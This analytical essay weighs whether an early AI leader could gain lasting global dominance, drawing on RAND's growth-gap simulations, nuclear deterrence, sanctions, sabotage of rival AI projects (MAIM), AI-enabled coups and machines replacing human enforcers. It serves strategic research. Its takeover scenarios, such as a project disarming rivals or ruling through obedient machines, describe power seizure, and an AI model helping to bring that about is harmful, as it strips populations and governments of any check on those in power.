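Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson gives diffusion too much weight. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's research runs at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a robot would be obsolete by the time a rival copied it. Secrets would also be safer because AI systems would do the research, leaving few human employees for a spy to recruit. Kokotajlo thinks even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

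Davidson answers that rivals would also have capable AI, so copying would speed up too. Companies with rare skills could hold out for better terms, and ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. He also expects the burst of software progress to slow eventually. Rivals could then catch up in AI before most of the new factories were built.

Kokotajlo agrees that a long industrial phase would give rivals time to catch up or nearly catch up, but he expects the software and industrial phases to overlap. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how quickly a leader could use better AI to build more factories.

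### How fast factories could multiply

Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, so that the total stock keeps doubling. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI this stock could double about once a year. A country with a quarter of the world's physical capital would then overtake the rest of the world combined in less than two years, if other countries' stock did not grow and all the new machines stayed in the country that built them. Davidson's example of the German factories is a reason to doubt that the machines would all stay there.

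*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Mathematics and simulation should speed up most, and work that depends on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, should speed up less. Robots and factories probably fall in between, because engineers can simulate much of a design but still have to build and test it. This favours Davidson's side of his argument with Kokotajlo, although nobody has seen how much very capable AI could reduce testing.

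Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might keep for a while by buying up most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else owns, about $400 trillion, before they caught up in AI. Davidson generously assumes the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. If its capital doubled every year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

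Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was a bad bet. He later found the company's success more plausible because the relevant AI is what exists after an intelligence explosion, which would be much more capable than the first AGI. He still calls it unlikely. It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help its rivals, but the company has to build on the territory of a government with strong reasons to stop it.

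### Claiming resources in space

A country with 90% of world output could still lose its lead. Its growth would stop once technology neared its limits, and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in theory raise its output about a billionfold, provided it didn't run out of raw materials. Countries that later developed the same technology would find little left to claim.

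It's less clear that a country could become dominant this way in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the danger and resisted. It could claim more if arriving first brought a large advantage, or if it convinced the others that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves the question open. The space argument therefore mainly supports the fifth condition, that the order lasts, and it depends on an industry that doesn't exist yet.

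### RAND's model of a growing lead

Davidson's equation treats an economy as one number, while Tobias Sytsma's model in RAND's report separates several sources of a lead. He looks for a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that economic feedback keeps widening so that rivals can't restore the balance in time. He says such a lead doesn't imply that the leader can compel anyone by force.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in their capacity to run it. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so zero means the blocs are level. Three equations give the rate at which each gap changes:

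- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h). The technology gap changes with a temporary head start (φ), with its own size (λx·x) and with learning from use (β). Only use that the hardware can support counts, hence the smaller of z and h.
- Deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0). Better AI spreads more widely (ρ), but a brake (τ) applies whenever the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.
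- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h. The leader spends part of its extra income on hardware. Here y is the income gap, which depends on the other gaps, and μ is how strongly income feeds investment.

The symbols ξ and ψ stand for the temporary head starts in deployment and hardware. The three λ terms determine whether each gap shrinks or grows by itself. For example, if λx is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap about every five years.

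One of two ways a lead can become self-sustaining is through an intelligence explosion, in which having better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. Sytsma represents this with a positive λx. At the highest value he considers, 0.50, a twofold lead becomes fourfold in 1.4 years and sixteenfold in another 1.4, even with no contribution from the model's other terms. Within his ranges, any positive λx makes the blocs diverge.

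A lead can also grow through accumulation, even if the technology gap would close by itself. Using AI improves it, and better AI gets more use. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows through this loop if βρ is greater than λx·λz, meaning that learning and adoption together outweigh the forces that close the two gaps. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.25, their product is 0.0625, so the lead grows, though slowly.

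When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI and learns more from it. The lead then grows if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ), at least when investment responds quickly to income. A chip shortage can therefore slow the leader down but still protect its lead, because the leader can afford more chips than the follower can.

### What the simulations found

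Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most values at random from wide ranges. He compared head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and economies where investment responds quickly or slowly.

In each of these eight scenarios, 20% to 24% of runs converged, meaning the follower was on course to catch up. The share of runs that reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start barely changed how often the blocs diverged, but it made extreme gaps more common.

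In the remaining runs, the blocs diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Many countries today are that much richer than others without being able to give them orders.

Of the 2,024 runs in which the gap reached 100-fold, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Nearly all the others reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the loop between use and learning alone. The gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold with an explosion, and longer without one.

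Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and to the supplies it needs to expand its hardware. Under containment, the follower and its partners keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

| Follower's policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
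|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting sooner helped the follower. During an explosion, strong denial worked in about a quarter of runs if it started early. But the follower can use denial only if it controls something the leader needs and hasn't yet replaced.

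Denial does poorly against an explosion partly because of how Sytsma set up the test. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx of 0.30 falls to 0.24, and the lead continues to reinforce itself.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

RAND's figures of 39% to 62% are the shares of simulated runs in which AGI produces a 100-fold gap, not the chance that it will do so in reality. They depend on how often Sytsma put an intelligence explosion into the model. He drew λx, which is positive when a technology lead reinforces itself, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. As a result, 62.5% of the draws assume a self-reinforcing lead, and all of those diverge.

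The results differ sharply between the two groups. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 runs with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap, or roughly 78% of those 2,500. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. If the chance of a self-reinforcing lead were 20% instead of 62.5%, a 100-fold gap would occur in about 20% of cases. That figure would still depend on Sytsma's guesses about everything else, including the strength of learning from use, for which he says there is no precedent.

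The upper limit of 0.50 is also a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from software progress that doubles effective compute every six months, and assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast. He also assumes that half of the progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after copying. The result is about 0.5, but this is how much the gap would widen in a year, whereas the model multiplies it by the size of the gap. The model therefore matches the calculation only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger leads, the model assumes faster widening than the calculation supports.

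Sytsma's model keeps the rate of catching up fixed, however far behind the follower is. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large without growing forever. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and works reliably, and he leaves out new alliances. The model shows that a lead could keep growing for purely economic reasons, but judging how likely that is requires evidence from outside the model.

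### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says that their abilities have grown rapidly for five years and treats a further acceleration as an open question. Its July note discusses a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists that uses simple models to study how AI might accelerate AI research.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has also tested AI directly on a piece of AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs $2,500. It then gave six AI models the record-holding version from March 2026 and allowed them up to $10,000 of compute. AI agents have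 made only small contributions so far. The task was hard, since people had already found the easy improvements and spent most of their own time on ideas that failed.

AI companies describe much more progress in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that can write and edit entire files. Anthropic credited its systems with 26% of research work in August, but that share doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did that work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI probably speeds up some of the remaining work too, but the fourfold speed-up behind Sytsma's upper limit would require much more automation and enough chips to test all the extra ideas. AI does help to improve AI, but none of this shows that the feedback is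 strong enough to sustain itself.

### How quickly others catch up

The best evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these stay close behind the best closed models, a leader has trouble keeping its methods secret. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put the average lag at three months.

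The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap on public tests would then be closer to eight months. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, and no public comparison includes those.

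A lag of four to eight months is short by the standards of most industries, and it suggests that the leader is not yet out of reach. The measurements use methods too different to show that the lag is growing. But they come from a period in which people still do much of the research. If progress ran 100 times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the follower would be behind by about 33 years of progress at today's pace. Copying would have to speed up almost as much as invention to prevent this, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it would.

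Open models also do little to close the hardware gap. China has much less compute, so a Chinese company with a perfect copy of the best American model could run far fewer instances of it. In Sytsma's equations, copying shrinks x but leaves h unchanged, and the leader can still use its extra income to buy more hardware. A rival that could copy every model but couldn't get enough chips might therefore keep falling behind, although in the simulations this kind of lead usually grew more slowly and was much easier to stop.

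## Whether a richer, better-equipped power could compel other states

In RAND's report on decisive economic advantage, Sytsma warns that the term "is not a claim about coercive dominance". He thinks whether a huge economic lead would bring political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and what governments choose to do. Afghanistan supports his caution. In 2021, US output per person was more than 100 times Afghanistan's, about the gap Sytsma uses to mark extreme dominance, yet the Taliban retook the country after twenty years of war.

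A leader has four main ways to turn wealth and technology into obedience.

| Route | What the leader needs | What it costs | How the target can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Forces that can beat an army and then hold the country | Lives, money and the alarm of other states | Guerrilla war, allies, nuclear weapons |
| Threat | The means to do great harm, and a target that believes it will | Little if the target yields, a war or a climbdown if it doesn't | Calling the bluff, threatening back |
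| Denial of inputs | A chokepoint, and no other willing supplier | Lost sales, and a target that learns to do without | Stockpiles, smuggling, substitutes |
| Buying up assets | Money, willing sellers and courts that uphold the sale | The purchase price | Refusing to sell, taxing, nationalising |

The quietest way for a richer power to gain control of scarce resources is to buy them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an early leader could buy the best sites for power stations, sign exclusive deals for critical minerals before others saw what they were worth, or build huge solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear. But ownership lasts only as long as the host government respects it or the owner can enforce it. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956, and Britain and France invaded to get the canal back. The United States opposed the invasion and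 withheld financial support while the pound was falling. Britain couldn't continue without American money, so it gave in.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had by far the world's largest economy. No country in modern times has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage. The United States did not use that position to impose a world order, and the reasons matter for AI.

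The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it sounded. According to declassified figures, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. A large team needed about two days to assemble each of the early bombs, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

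The Soviet Union could also retaliate without an atomic bomb. The Red Army occupied eastern Germany, and American planners doubted that they could stop it from overrunning Western Europe. The United States had cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million by mid-1947 because voters wanted the soldiers home.

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly to force a settlement. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. The American government did not take up either idea.

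In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In its view, the plan would have frozen Soviet research while the Americans kept both their weapons and their knowledge. The plan was never adopted, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

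While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, Stalin's allies took power in Czechoslovakia and his troops blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The monopoly may have kept him from going further, since he never tried to shoot down the planes supplying the city. The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from acting, from what he called compellence, which makes an opponent do something. A global hierarchy would require constant compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to give way in public and may expect more demands to follow.

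The United States was short of bombs, aircraft and information about targets. A country that led in AI and whose factories doubled every year could soon have plenty of all three, but it might still lack the will to use them. A democracy with a four-year lead would face the same choice that Russell put to the Americans, and it would probably also misjudge how long the lead would last.

### What sanctions have achieved

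Cutting a country off from chips, minerals or AI services is a form of economic sanction. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott examined 115 sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 both on how far the target met the demand and on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. By that measure, sanctions succeeded in 40 cases, or 34%.

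The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 cases. In eight the target never conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That reduces the success rate from 34% to about 4%.

Elliott replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions could replace war, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped, including alongside military pressure. Her question is more relevant to a leading power that would have drones as well as chips. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, added in 2003 that counts of this kind leave out many successes, because governments that expect to give in often do so when sanctions are only threatened.

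The size of the demand matters more here than the dispute over counting. In the 2007 edition of their study, Hufbauer and his colleagues found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was a modest policy change and about 30% of the time when it was regime change. Permanent subordination is a larger demand than nearly any in either dataset. Governments have endured great hardship rather than give in to much smaller demands, and North Korea built nuclear weapons under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world.

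The record of past sanctions may still understate what an AI leader could do. Most targets of sanctions found someone else to trade with. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on a single foreign AI system would have no other supplier in the first weeks after being cut off, and might never find one if the leader produced 90% of world output. But governments can foresee this danger, and many would pay for a worse system of their own to avoid it.

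### Poor states with nuclear weapons

The main objection to the idea that a rich country could compel all others is that some of them have nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters Moscow considers vital, because Russia can always take steps that make nuclear war more likely.

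This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. A state does not need as many weapons as its attacker to have one. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Nearly half of the world's people live in those countries. Even if the United States led in AI and could compel every state without nuclear weapons, the other eight nuclear powers, with a little over 40% of humanity, would remain outside its control. They could also trade with weaker states and arm them, which would give those states a way out of the hierarchy.

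Nuclear weapons protect a state's territory and regime much better than they protect its other interests. No government would start a nuclear war over software standards or a mining contract. A patient leading state could therefore make a long series of demands, each too small to justify the risk of war, until its rival had little independence left. The rival's best defence would be to declare early which demands it would fight over and convince the leading state that it would do so. That becomes harder if the rival's own officials depend on the leading state's technology.

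### Whether AI could make retaliation unreliable

Lalwani listed three ways an attacker could undermine a rival's second strike: destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and building missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived. AI could help with each, but there is disagreement over whether it could help enough.

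Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear powers' ability to retaliate has been secure mainly because attacking a whole arsenal is too expensive. He compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses the arms race. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading AI country's costs of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. That country could then afford satellites and underwater drones to search for submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

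Pimpale's own figures suggest that automating office work alone won't make interceptors as cheap as he assumes. In his example, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make it as expensive as the missile. At two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that for nothing and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The other costs would therefore have to fall a lot too. Pimpale expects this to happen to some extent, because the price of many components mostly reflects engineering and testing.

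A leader might not need cheaper defences if it was rich enough. If it took ten dollars of defence to counter each dollar of offence, a country with 100 times its rival's income could outspend it. But the United States already has 15 times Russia's economy and has not built a shield that makes Russian missiles harmless, so money is evidently not the only obstacle.

Winter-Levy thinks submarines would remain extremely difficult to find even with AI. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. A rival can also use jamming and decoys. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, so submarines can become vulnerable for a time, but an attacker has to find every submarine and every mobile launcher at the same moment. Winter-Levy cites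 a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Destroying all of a country's submarines at sea would be difficult even for an attacker very likely to destroy each one. Suppose there are ten submarines and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% each, it still has about a 10% chance of missing at least one. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and a defence that stopped 90% of them would let 20 through. However, the chances might not be independent, because a new detection method that found one submarine might well find them all.

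If science speeds up a great deal, an attacker might find ways to defeat a fleet of missile submarines before the defender could replace it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. The paper also describes a future in which constant innovation preserves the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

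Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusion, so the two sides disagree more about the speed of takeoff than about submarines. The attacker would have to design, build and launch its satellites, drones and interceptors before the rival could respond. Whether it could do so depends on how quickly better AI leads to more factories, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about.

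The leader would also have to trust the result. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would believe it. No one can rehearse a surprise attack on a real arsenal, and a mistake could kill tens of millions of people. Pimpale answers that the leader might never need to attack, because it would have enormous leverage in every negotiation if both sides believed it could win. Shanahan suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that doubt on one side might be enough. He warns that reliable detection of submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

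### How the weaker side could respond

A country that feared losing its ability to launch a second strike could build more nuclear weapons. China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads today to about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. They also argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would help until the leading country could neutralise each new missile for less than it cost to build. Limiting interceptors or satellites by treaty would be cheaper, but he doubts the leading country would sign a treaty that benefited only its rival.

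The weaker side could also make retaliation automatic. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that a system like the Soviet Dead Hand can help ensure that a country's missiles launch even if a first strike destroys its leaders and communications. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that advanced AI might let a state commit itself irrevocably to retaliate, even when retaliation would hurt it too. A state with such a commitment would be hard to coerce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that automation will appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

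Trying to build a hierarchy by threatening nuclear states could lead, through a false alarm, to a nuclear war that leaves nobody with much to control. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that such a report could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. An automatic system might have treated the warning as real.

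### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Instead of protecting its missiles, a country could try to stop its rival from getting so far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one major power tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, others would sabotage the project. Because every government would foresee this, they expect that none would make an all-out bid for dominance.

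The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. To limit escalation, the proposal would have governments talk to each other and agree on ways to verify each other's activities, and companies build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Timing matters much more for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence, because MAIM has to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack.

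AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would often get the timing wrong. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves few traces. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they were watching China closely. Progress could come in bursts that end before a government decides what to do, and in a dozen laboratories at once. A government might miss a breakthrough and lose everything, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for one and start a war. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to.

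Better spying would not necessarily solve this, because the information that lets a country monitor a project might also help it copy the project. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, treats the difficulty of observing thresholds as one of the first limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Even missile strikes would have to come in time. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says any such plan rests on the key assumption that outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it before it leads to AI smarter than people.

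AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that the race to superintelligence would create these tensions anyway. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM causes instability, and it also makes an unopposed rise to world power less plausible. But it provides little evidence about whether sabotage would succeed. Sabotage also has no obvious target if a country pulls ahead through years of investment in factories and chips rather than through one decisive project. By the time such a lead looked threatening, a rival might have to attack a large part of the country's economy.

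### From leading project to world government

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and Rose Hadshar describe how one project might end up governing the world without setting out to conquer it. They present the paper as work in progress and hold its conclusions weakly.

MacAskill and Hadshar's argument starts with control of the AI. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board soon controls systems far more capable than anything outsiders have. They think the project might then quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. The project itself would decide whether to give power back.

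A national AI project's chance of compelling other states depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar think other countries could restrain such a project by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chipmaking machines, until they got access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A coalition of countries would be harder to restrain because it could contain the entire chip supply chain and would have fewer powerful enemies.

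They nevertheless prefer a coalition of democracies, because its members could check one another. In a footnote they suppose that each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.16% (0.2⁴). This assumes that the four decide independently, and one reader of the note warned that failures in different democracies could be correlated. Even a coalition that stayed democratic inside could rule outsiders by force, so its internal checks could leave outsiders less protected than members.

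MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might steal the model or bomb the data centres. But a project that could disarm everyone could also break those assurances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that countries might bind their automated armies to obey a treaty in a way others could verify. They would have to do this before one side became strong enough to refuse.

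This account depends most on the leading power being able to disarm the others. Strong evidence that one country could find and disable all of a rival's nuclear forces, and keep that ability despite countermeasures, would do more than any economic forecast to make worldwide compulsion believable. Without that ability, a leader with 90% of world output could probably still coerce most states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. It could also put pressure on China or Russia, but would have to stop short of demands that either would risk a nuclear war to resist.

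## Whether rulers would still need soldiers and officials

When a government gives in to a stronger power, someone still has to enforce the new terms every day in every town. The fourth condition is that the leader can enforce them without the cooperation of the people it rules. Every political order based on force has so far needed people to apply that force, and those people can refuse, change sides or take power themselves.

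In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in the city of Timișoara. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered his security forces to clear the square. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within days soldiers had arrested and tried Ceaușescu, and shot him and his wife.

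### How dictators lose power

Most dictators who are overthrown are removed by insiders rather than by a popular uprising. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian rulers who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left office under their country's own rules, such as through an election or hereditary succession.

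| How the ruler fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik traces this to the way dictators share power. A dictator usually governs with allies, such as party leaders and generals, and is tempted to take more power at their expense. No independent authority can make him keep his agreements with them, so their only effective deterrent is the threat to replace him. Relying on soldiers for repression is also dangerous, because the resources that let them crush a regime's opponents also let them act against the regime. Once a ruler can't survive without his soldiers, they can demand money and influence. Egypt's army, for example, runs a large group of businesses. In Tunisia, President Ben Ali kept his army small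 and badly equipped so it couldn't threaten him.

These figures are weaker evidence about the safety of ordinary people than they seem. A coup usually changes who is at the top of a hierarchy and leaves everyone else where they were. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, Soviet citizens got a new ruler but the same system. People at the bottom benefit when enforcers refuse to shoot, as in Romania, or when the ruler holds back because he fears they might refuse.

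A few dictators take so much power from their allies that the allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls these rulers established autocrats. Stalin and Fidel Castro are examples. Svolik expects such rulers to be rare, because they must first win several confrontations with their allies, who may rebel at any of them. A ruler with an army of obedient machines might start out in the position that Stalin reached only after years of purges.

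### How fear of revolt won people the vote

Rulers have also had to make concessions to people outside the government. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, even though the rich could expect poorer voters to tax them more heavily. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite did this to prevent a revolution.

In their model, the elite couldn't just hand out money, because the poor wouldn't believe promises of future payments. Suppose the poor are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten. The elite will pay them in that year but has no reason to in the other nine, and the poor know this. The vote gives them a say over taxes every year, including the years when they couldn't revolt. British taxes did rise afterwards, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

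In the model, if the poor could revolt in almost any year, the elite could keep all its political power, because everyone would expect its payments to the poor to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the 19th century, set up a welfare state. If the poor can never revolt, the elite in the model gives them neither votes nor money. An army and police force made up of machines could make revolt impossible.

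Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to their paper, so a separate test of the idea is stronger evidence than the original algebra. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied voting reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Strikes and riots at home are a poor measure of the threat of revolution, because the same political troubles might cause both the riots and the reform. Aidt and Jensen therefore looked at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could frighten a government but were not caused by its own politics. They found strong support for the theory in two statistical models. Some politicians openly gave the same reason for reform. Lord Grey told the British Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

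Other causes played a part. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalries within the elite probably contributed, especially to votes for women.

Governments also needed ordinary men to fight. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), traced the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the land it marched through. Railways could carry the men and their food, and from about 1859 states could put 10% of their population in uniform. Armies shrank again after about 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets precisely, although the evidence for this change is weaker.

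These studies don't establish that mass armies won people the vote, or that robot armies would lose it for them. Onorato and colleagues explain the size of armies and don't test voting rights, but they cite research that links mass war to higher taxes on the rich. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that wars triggered voting reforms, but it was weaker than their evidence on revolution.

Events since 1970 also count against a simple version of the argument. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many European countries did so after the Cold War, but they didn't take the vote away from the men they no longer drafted. Those governments still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police. AI would be a greater danger than the cruise missile because it could end all these needs at about the same time.

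### How machines could take over from loyal people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways soldiers, police and spies tie a government to its population. The government can't do too much harm to the groups it recruits them from, because the recruits might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. Machines that always obeyed would weaken both ties. AI officials would also appeal to a ruler, since they wouldn't take bribes or build up their own following. Kulveit and colleagues say this depends on someone having successfully controlled the AI.

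In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. All their scenarios depend on AI far more capable than today's.

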